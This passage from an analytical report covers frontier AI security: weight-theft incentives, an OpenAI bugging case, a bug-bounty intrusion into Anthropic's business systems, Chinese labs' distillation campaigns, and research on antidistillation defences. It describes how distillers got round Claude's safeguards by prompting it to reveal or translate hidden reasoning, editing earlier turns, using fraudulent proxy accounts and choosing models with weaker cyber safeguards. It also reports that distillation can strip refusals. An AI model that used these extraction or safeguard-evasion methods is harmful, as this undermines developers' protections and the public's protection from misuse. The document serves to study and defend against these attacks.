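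The shortfall equals *k* times the logarithm of the ratio of society's loss to the company's, so it grows in proportion to *k*, the cost of reducing the risk. If stopping a determined state made each reduction ten times as expensive, *k* would be $500 million. The company would then spend about $350 million and accept a 10% risk, while society would want it to spend about $1.8 billion and leave a 0.5% risk. The shortfall would be largest for defenses against the attackers that RAND's upper levels are meant to stop.

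In the formula, security rises smoothly with spending, but one forgotten server can undo years of investment. The formula also counts only money, so it omits the lead a company can lose through a delay like Anthropic's month-long hold on training.

The company's loss from a theft can also vary. Johnson quotes Anthropic's warning that misuse of its models could bring legal liability, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Heavier liability would raise the company's loss and push its security spending towards the public's preferred level. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and its loss depends on who the thief is. A rival that sells access to a stolen model takes away customers, while a terrorist group doesn't, so the commercial motive may be weakest against some of the thieves the public has most reason to fear.

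Theft of a harmless model can hurt its owner more than it hurts the public. The owner loses sales, but the public might even gain from cheaper access, at least until developers became less willing to invest. The $100 billion figure makes sense only for a model that could do great damage.

The example also considers only one company. A thief who can't break into the best-protected developer may try another with a similar model, and Google DeepMind warned in its framework that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. Securing a model's weights also achieves little once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

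### The recording device at OpenAI

Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 tested defences against insiders and weak suppliers. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a conference-room television, plugged into a USB port. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives the details from the criminal complaint. Security footage showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, about six times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera, and the FBI says it recorded him entering and checking behind the television. Officers arrested him on 9 October, and the company fired him.

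OpenAI says its own models helped it trace the device. It also says it has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, not stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to start in January, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A judge at first held him as a flight risk but agreed in late November to release him on a $1 million bond. The defence said prosecutors had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds for assuming the investigation was over.

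Even if the accusation is true, a microphone can't copy terabytes of weights. It could pick up research methods, which RAND's 2026 report describes as harder to protect because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Losing such methods would mainly reduce the company's lead, although RAND adds that some could help others build dangerous systems. The countermeasures are much the same in either case. RAND's SL3 for weights already includes routine searches for unauthorized devices and a programme to detect disloyal staff.

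### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that these were sales, personnel and IT systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, founded Cathedral. It sells AI security tools to government and business, so a dramatic finding was good for its business.

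The fullest account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on a draft of Cathedral's findings that the *Washington Post* reviewed. The researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. They got in through flaws in commercial software Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organizations.

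Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained limited access, including to some customers' and partners' contact details and basic account records. It said they never reached weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. By its account, Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside products. If so, the 12-hour figure probably leaves out the failed attempt. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

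The companies also disagree about how Cathedral conducted the test. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the findings at the *Post*'s invitation. He called the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he acknowledged that every company struggles with this risk.

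The intrusion doesn't show that Cathedral could have taken the weights. But salary details and internal messages could help an attacker decide which employees to deceive or bribe, and both tactics are on RAND's list. RAND also expects a company at SL3 to hold its suppliers to an equivalent standard.

### What tighter security costs outside testing

Weight security hinders outside researchers who need more than ordinary use of a model. For example, RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) limits how many queries one account can send to a model. This is a sensible precaution against copying, but it inconveniences evaluators who run thousands of tests.

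Some safety research also needs access to the weights. To find out what a thief could do with a model, a tester may have to train a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Testers may also have to record the model's internal activity, which produces large amounts of data, to look for signs of deception that don't appear in its answers. Strict limits on access and output obstruct both kinds of work, even for the developer's own safety staff. Some of RAND's experts wanted to allow no more than a few dozen people to access the weights, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

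Developers have a fair reason not to give outside evaluators copies of the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. The usual alternative is for the evaluator to work in a secure room on the company's computers, perhaps with a member of staff present, and take away results but no weights. The software RAND describes for SL3 could also let the evaluator run approved experiments without being able to copy the files. SL5 requires supervision even for the company's own employees, so an outsider who accepts the same rules need not add much risk.

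A secure room has drawbacks of its own. It can hold only a few people, and other researchers can't easily repeat their tests. The company can see what the visitors are looking for and may insist on checking their results before they leave. A check for hidden weights or dangerous instructions is reasonable, but the company could also use it to remove findings that are merely embarrassing.

Secrecy about the defences is harder to overcome. At SL4, RAND treats important details of the security system as sensitive, so the public can't tell whether a company meets the standard in its own safety policy. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for a skilled outside team to inspect the system's design and code and then try to break in. Such a team could confirm a company's claims without publishing the details, provided the company lets it report successful break-ins.

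## Distillation as a commercial loss and as a safety risk

A company whose model weights are never stolen can still lose much of their value, because a competitor can train another model on the first model's answers. Developers complain that large-scale distillation is unfair to them and also endangers the public. They have published plenty of evidence that it happens, but much less about how dangerous it is.

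### How a campaign works

Training a student model takes more answers than one account could collect without attracting notice. Laboratories in China have a further obstacle, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. They get around both problems with proxy services, or "transfer stations", which pass requests on to an American model and hide who sent them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's first disclosure on the subject, describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that operators open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers.

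A single distillation request often looks innocent. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, a request any office worker might make. But tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all exercising one narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. A distiller can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts, then use the grades as rewards to train the student further. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that people now call this distillation too, although the word traditionally often meant training on the teacher's probabilities for each possible output.

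Reasoning traces are harder to collect, because Claude gives users a summary or an encrypted reference instead of the raw text. Distillers have told it to include its reasoning in the answer, or to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Claude's defences stopped most of them, and the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to turn the encrypted references back into text in a later session.

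Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, ran captured traces back through Claude to clean them before training its GLM models on them.

### What the accusers have published

Before Anthropic's disclosures, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter. In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

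By September Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and much larger volumes. Anthropic gives figures for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers |
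| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with users of certain coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned reasoning traces |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |

The other two used middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company.

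Some of this harmed people outside the competition between developers. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but the company was sending their requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Others exposed passwords and internal documents. That is a serious breach of privacy even if no one trains a dangerous model on the results.

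The US government backed the accusation the same month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

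The advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Those two could have contributed only to later versions.

The counts also call for some care. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that they are companies' allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and that they cover different periods. It includes this warning even though SCSP, a Washington think tank, wants to protect America's lead. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, payment methods and account data that outsiders can't inspect. The denial from Alibaba that SCSP records concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

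Even if every count is accurate, people can disagree about which conduct was wrong. Fortune (2026) asked where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins, since developers routinely distill models. LawAI argues that policy should target illegitimate access rather than distillation itself. On that view, the offence is the use of stolen cards and false identities.

### From terms of service to safety

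OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement on sharing information. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as covering attackers and their methods, along with "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum dated its brief on adversarial distillation 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its first disclosure. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts that broke their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that US officials estimate such copying costs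 American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. The Forum, whose information sharing covered catastrophic risks, was now also helping rival companies deal with breaches of contract.

The shared date suggests that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated, but that would be normal for a company and its industry body, so it is weak evidence about motive. The Forum's definition of the problem is better evidence. The Forum counts distillation as authorized if it takes place inside a company or under a permissive open-source licence. A student model can lose its refusals in either case, but the Forum's warning applies only to copying without permission, so its scope matches the owner's rights more closely than the danger.

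Property rights shaped the Forum's definition, but that doesn't make its safety concern a pretext, and there are fair reasons to define the problem this way. A company that distills its own model can test the result and add safeguards before release. If the teacher is an open-weight model, anyone who wants to misuse it already can, and a smaller student may add little risk. The Forum also ties its concern to particular skills, warning, for example, that distilled coding ability could help with cyberattacks and that scientific reasoning could matter for chemical and biological weapons.

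### The safety argument

To conclude that unauthorized distillation makes catastrophic misuse more likely, one has to accept four claims:

- The student gains dangerous capabilities from the teacher.
- It does not gain the teacher's safeguards.
- Its makers release it widely.
- People then use it to do harm they could not otherwise have done.

#### What the student gains

A teacher model that refuses dangerous requests can still pass on dangerous skills. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers collected a leading model's answers to harmless chemistry questions and used them to train open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. The trained models could produce high-quality instructions for extremely harmful tasks. To find out how much the teacher had contributed, the researchers repeated the training with the open-weight model's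 own answers.

Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that distilling a leading model's general reasoning made a student model better at biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Refusing harmful requests is therefore not enough to protect against distillation.

It is harder to say how much distillation has helped the accused companies. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. By its rough reading of the chart, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, which is consistent with distillation having a large effect. But good engineering could also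 close a gap, and SCSP says benchmark scores can't distinguish its effect from that of distillation. The gap also widened for most of 2025, while, according to the agencies, several distillation campaigns were under way.

#### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic's wording has changed over the year. In February it wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that safeguards "do not transfer". In October it wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had in practice released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". The first two statements are about how distillation affects a model, while the third is about what companies chose to do.

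Filters and account checks certainly don't transfer to a student model trained on Claude's answers, because they are separate systems that run alongside Claude. Refusals are part of Claude's behaviour, so a student could learn them from examples, but a distiller who wants coding answers has little reason to collect refusals.

Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which students that had already learned to refuse harmful requests were trained only on harmless tasks. The students got better at those tasks but also became more willing to help with harmful ones, across several model families. The fixed text that framed each request during training made the effect stronger. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, using a low-compute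 method called LoRA, and relied on other models to judge the answers, so the size of the effect may differ in a full-scale campaign.

Even well-meant distillation can go wrong. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to teach student models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals. The training made the students less safe. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave way to only 3.1% of the attempts, and the researchers suspect that distillation magnified its small lapses. The paper also cites earlier findings that training on entirely benign material written by people can weaken refusals. If so, part of the damage comes from further training in general, and companies that never copied another company's model would face it too.

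*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a trainer can deliberately pass on a teacher model's safety behaviour. Its researchers adjusted a teacher until it refused nearly everything, including most of 805 harmless requests. The students acquired its safety behaviour but not its tendency to refuse harmless requests. An unauthorized distiller can't adjust Claude in this way, but it could use a teacher of its own. The real distillation campaigns are harder to judge, partly because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out, people who evaluate students tend to check whether they kept the teacher's skills, not its safety traits.

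Refusals therefore tend to weaken unless someone works to keep them. A distilled model's safety depends a good deal on its makers, who could, for example, train it again to refuse dangerous requests or leave material on cyberattacks out of its training data.

A Chinese laboratory that built an equally capable model without copying would not have had Anthropic's filters either. Distillation mainly lets a company with weaker safeguards reach a given level of ability sooner and at lower cost. That is a real risk, but its size depends on how much time the copying saved, which nobody outside the laboratories knows.

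#### Who gets the student, and what they do with it

The claim about wide release is true of some models and not others. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, which the NSA, CISA and FBI say it trained partly on data from GPT-4o. Moonshot can't add filters to downloaded copies or ban people who misuse them, as a company could if it kept its student model on a server. Anthropic also worries about use by armies and surveillance agencies, which wouldn't require public release. SCSP finds documented state use or research for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

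There is little evidence of harm from distilled models in particular. The September report describes many serious crimes, but the attackers used Claude, not a distilled copy. One was a Russian-speaking spy who used it to rewrite malware whenever security software detected it. These cases show that capable models help criminals and that Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop all of them, but not how much more the same people could have done with a distilled copy that lacked safeguards.

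Zhipu's campaign comes closest to the case the safety argument describes, because the company was after a dangerous skill. Before releasing GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles to collect a leading American model's solutions. They tried Claude Fable first, but its safeguards against cyberattacks got in the way. They then switched to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Fable's ordinary safeguards against misuse thus also protected it against copying.

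### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic claimed in an October post to have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes three layers of defence.

The company first restricted access to reasoning traces. Attackers often edited the conversation preceding Claude's reasoning to make the model reveal it. Customers who opened accounts after 31 August 2026 for the API, which lets other software use Claude, can't make such edits on recent models. Older models can't read the traces of newer ones, and only the organization that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning.

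Anthropic also built a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, close to the standard Anthropic sets for its safeguards against biological weapons. The third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

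The company's main evidence for protecting traces comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much this difference matters depends on the student's score before training. Summaries would remove more than half of the gain from distillation if the student started at 65%, but only about a fifth if it started at 40%. In either case, a distiller can still learn a lot from what Claude shows everybody.

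The headline figure also needs care. Anthropic measures "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), but it can count only the distillers it has identified, so the total leaves out any campaign it didn't detect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the company concedes that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past all the new defences, and doesn't know how long the gains will last.

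The original volumes were also enormous. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, more than MiniMax's entire campaign in the February disclosure. This comparison is rough because tokens and exchanges are different units. But Anthropic has found that a student model can gain significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a 99% cut would be much more convincing.

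#### What honest users pay

Even a false alarm rate below 0.1% can block many legitimate requests, because it applies to a very large number of them. Suppose that one in a thousand of a million requests is an attempt to extract reasoning, and that the classifier catches 90% of those attempts. It would block 900 real attempts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also block 999 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. These proportions are invented, and Anthropic's rate is lower than 0.1%, but the rarer the attempts are, the larger the share of blocked requests that are legitimate.

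Some of those people now pay for an answer they never get. Others had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier messages. Anthropic can ask users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. In February it said it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters abused them most. Honest academics and security researchers also rely on these routes. Hiding reasoning traces also makes it harder for others to monitor a model's reasoning.

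### Distillers as paying customers

Anthropic says that turning distillers away cost it "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens. It argues that AI companies often have an incentive to do nothing about distillation, because defences are expensive and distillers are customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* goes further, saying that the gap can close fully only if developers restrict who may use a model, which conflicts with selling AI as a service.

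The point holds for a company that considers only the next quarter, but over a longer period the losses from copying could outweigh the revenue. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, five trillion tokens would bring in $50 million. US officials estimate that copying costs the industry billions of dollars in profit a year, and even a tenth of that loss would exceed the revenue. The company might also lose some of the revenue, since charges to stolen credit cards can be reversed.

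But the company that sells to a distiller keeps all the revenue, while the new competitor takes business from every developer. If Anthropic turns Zhipu away and another company serves it, Anthropic loses the sale and still has to compete with the improved GLM model. Each developer would like the others to refuse distillers but is somewhat tempted to serve them itself. This gives developers a commercial reason to share information through the Forum, and it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to publish its methods and urge others to adopt them, as it did in October.

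The lost revenue is weak evidence of a public-spirited motive. A factory owner might refuse to sell parts to a competitor, and lose money in the short term, without considering anyone's safety. Anthropic may well care about misuse, and its executives often say so, but a purely commercial company in its position would also have had good reason to give up the revenue.

### What profit alone would pay for

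Developers would do most of their work against fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and the extraction of reasoning even if copied models posed no danger. The distillation campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and general reasoning, skills that customers pay for. Research on altering a model's outputs to make them less useful for training has a similar commercial basis. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) object that unauthorized distillation takes unfair advantage of the effort and cost that developers put into their models.

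Anthropic has also used safeguards to enforce a rule against competition. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced hidden measures that would make the model less useful for developing competing models, which its terms of service already prohibited. The company estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison 2026, a software developer's blog). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which could be a safety reason. But unlike its limits on dangerous biology or hacking, these measures gave users no sign that they were active.

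A company has much less commercial reason to work on small-scale distillation by people who want to cause harm. The chemistry experiment used harmless questions and publicly downloadable models. A terrorist group that copied it would take no customers from Anthropic and might send too few requests to look like an industrial campaign, so defences designed to detect huge volumes and thousands of linked accounts could easily miss the group.

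A company would also earn little by finding out how to make refusals survive distillation. It might profit from showing that a competitor's model is unsafe, but not from helping to fix it. A student model that kept its teacher's refusals would be safer for the public but would still compete for the same customers.

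## Research on models that resist copying and alteration

Closing suspicious accounts stops only the copiers a developer can identify, and it doesn't help once somebody has the weights. Some researchers are therefore trying to build models that are hard to copy or alter. Many of them met on 6 December 2025 at Lock-LLM, a workshop on large language models (LLMs) at the AI conference NeurIPS. The call for papers, NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM* (2025), warns that unauthorized use of these models could lead to "intellectual property theft", disinformation and "bypass of safety alignments". It asks for one family of technical protections against all three.

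The programme for NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025) lists about 40 papers. One is by a team whose project began as a white paper for a cryptocurrency and AI start-up. Another is by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

### The workshop's five aims

The organizers wanted models that resist distillation, fine-tuning, compression and editing, and whose use always leaves a trace. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a fairly small set of examples. Compression stores the weights less precisely, or deletes the least important ones, so that the model can run on cheaper computers. Editing changes selected weights to alter a particular fact the model has learned.

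| What the model should resist | What its owner gains | What misuse prevention gains | What researchers could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Competitors can't train cheap substitutes | Fewer capable models without safeguards | Readable reasoning traces, and students for safety experiments |
| Fine-tuning | Customers can't adapt the model beyond their licence | Attackers can't train away its refusals | A way to test what an attacker could do, or to repair faults |
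| Compression | Customers have to use the version they paid for | A stolen copy needs more hardware | Versions that run on a university's computers |
| Editing | Nobody can pass off an altered model as the original | False information is harder to plant | A way to correct facts or erase dangerous knowledge |
| Untraceable use | Evidence against copiers and unlicensed users | A way to trace a harmful model to its source | Privacy, and a model without planted behaviour |

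The interests of a model's owner and the public align most closely on limiting fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, cites earlier findings that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress a model's refusals. However, safety testers also need to fine-tune models, so these limits could hinder their work.

Commercial interests and misuse prevention are much further apart on compression. Making a model hard to compress does little to prevent misuse, because someone able to steal a leading model can probably afford the computers to run it at full size. University groups often can't afford them, and may have to work with compressed models or none. Editing can plant a false claim about a vaccine or remove instructions for making a toxin, and a model that resisted every edit would prevent both.

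Distillation also has uses in safety research. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one as a possible way to remove, or perhaps detect, misalignment (aims the developer didn't intend). Only the developer, not outside researchers, could switch off a model's defences for such experiments.

### Changing what the model writes

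A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token is picked at random according to probabilities the model assigns. Antidistillation sampling shifts the odds towards tokens that make the text less useful for distillation, which is training another model (the student) on that text. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) gives three reasons for doing this: reasoning traces give away valuable intellectual property, companies hide the traces because they fear distillation, and students often lack the safe behaviour of the original model. The method could therefore help oversight, because companies would have less reason to hide their traces if showing them didn't help copiers.

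The developer doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. For each possible next token *x*, the method estimates whether training the proxy on *x* would make it worse at a chosen task, such as maths. The software then picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

exp( log *T*(*x*)/τ + λ · Δ(*x*) ).

Here *T*(*x*) is the teacher's original probability for the token, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Δ(*x*) is the rise in the proxy's error after a small training step on *x*, and λ sets the strength of the defence. For example, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, τ is 1, and λ · Δ is −0.5 for the more likely token and +0.5 for the other, the new probabilities are about 36% and 64%. The teacher now usually writes the token that was originally less likely.

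Calculating Δ directly would mean training and testing the proxy once for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They first calculate *g*, the direction of change in the proxy's weights θ that raises its error fastest. They then make a second proxy by moving the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction, and compare the probabilities *P* that the two proxies give each token:

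Δ(*x*) ≈ [ log *P*(*x*; θ + ε*g*) − log *P*(*x*; θ) ] / ε.

For tiny steps this matches the effect of training on *x*, apart from a constant factor. A token scores high if the slightly worse proxy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Running each proxy once scores the whole vocabulary.

In tests on maths problems, the teacher had 7 billion weights and the student 3 billion. Making the teacher's choices more random also spoils its traces, but the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before distillation left the student worse off than no distillation. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still score 70% when this happened. Even that would be a heavy loss for paying customers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same teacher, undefended, scored 87% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

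Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher. They retrain only its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. In effect, the training lowers

*L* − λ · *D*,

where *L* is the teacher's ordinary error and *D* is the average gap between its probabilities and those of one or more proxy students. A large *D* means that the teacher writes things a small model wouldn't expect, which are harder for it to learn. The researchers apply the second term only to the reasoning, so that the final answer stays correct.

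This treatment raised one teacher's GSM8K score by 1.5 points. A student trained on the teacher's altered outputs scored 22.7 points below the baseline student on the same test, and 39 points below it on common-sense questions. But the paper describes the baseline student inconsistently, first as a model distilled from the undefended teacher and elsewhere as a model with no distillation. If the baseline had no distillation, copying harmed the student. Otherwise, the drop might only cancel the gain from copying. The defence is also sensitive to λ, and raising it from 0.00003 to 0.0001 brought both teacher and student scores close to zero.

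When the defence worked, the altered teacher typically added words of doubt and needless checks to otherwise coherent reasoning. Anyone reading the trace to judge the model's confidence would see hesitation caused by the defence.

A third method has another model rewrite the teacher's traces, without changing the teacher. Ma and colleagues used a model to propose rewriting instructions and scored each by how much it reduced the accuracy of proxy students. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of maths problems. The teacher's accuracy rose, by about 22% on the harder set, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. A leading developer may not get the same benefit, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to correct it.

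Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) object in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that earlier defences leave visible damage, such as long strings of repeated words, which annoys users and helps copiers filter out the bad traces. Their method, TARS, deletes sentences from a finished trace. It scores each sentence by how strongly the later reasoning depends on it, and first removes influential sentences that express uncertainty, lay out a plan or check earlier work. The calculations and the answer mostly survive. But one of their examples of an influential sentence is "Wait, I made a mistake", which a person overseeing the model would want to see.

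Companies already use measures like these. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaked source code revealed two in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One silently adds made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions, and the other summarizes the model's reasoning between steps.

Li et al. and Ma et al. justify their defences by the cost of building a model. Savani et al. put intellectual property first among their reasons and safety third. The main experiments in all three papers tested maths and general knowledge, which suits the commercial purpose, but not whether a student model could still help with a dangerous task.

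### Tests against stronger copiers

Most of these results assume a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares several defences under the same assumption, describes its figures as upper bounds on the protection those defences give.

Libon and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling could reduce student models' accuracy by about 40% or only a few per cent, depending on how many questions the copier could ask. When the copier could ask more questions and use a feature that some developers offer their customers, the students recovered almost all the lost accuracy. The researchers warn that such a defence could be worse than none, because a company or regulator that trusts it may stop looking for something better.

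Allouah and colleagues compared a passive student, which treats all the teacher's answers alike, with an adaptive one that concentrates on the most useful. They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, the product of experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. Their results on GSM8K were as follows:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate an answer |
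|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

When the copier used an adaptive student, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by 5 points. It also lowered accuracy for the developer's own customers by 5 points and almost tripled the time per answer. The product of experts held the adaptive student back slightly more and added much less time, though it lowered customers' accuracy by about half a point more. Its traces were also easier to check step by step. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a defence can't be judged by the teacher's accuracy alone, because the traces must also stay fluent and usable.

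Someone who copies a model by distillation can also keep training the student afterward, as most developers do with their own models. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After further training, students distilled from the two milder versions performed almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher too weak to be worth copying or selling.

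Javaheri and colleagues found much the same with students trained on the summaries that companies show in place of full traces. These students started out behind those trained on full traces but ended up roughly level after further training. Javaheri and colleagues say that Anthropic's tests left out this further training, which makes the gap Anthropic measured between full traces and summaries less reassuring. Their experiments covered only maths, with students of at most 3 billion weights, so the gap might not close as fully for a large model learning to write software.

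Newer defences have survived some countermeasures. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased their rewritten traces, student models did even worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which proposes corrupting the style of a trace, also found that an older paraphrasing program did not restore the student's performance. In both cases the people who designed the defence also chose the attack, and antidistillation sampling had also looked strong until other groups tested it.

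### Weights that resist further training

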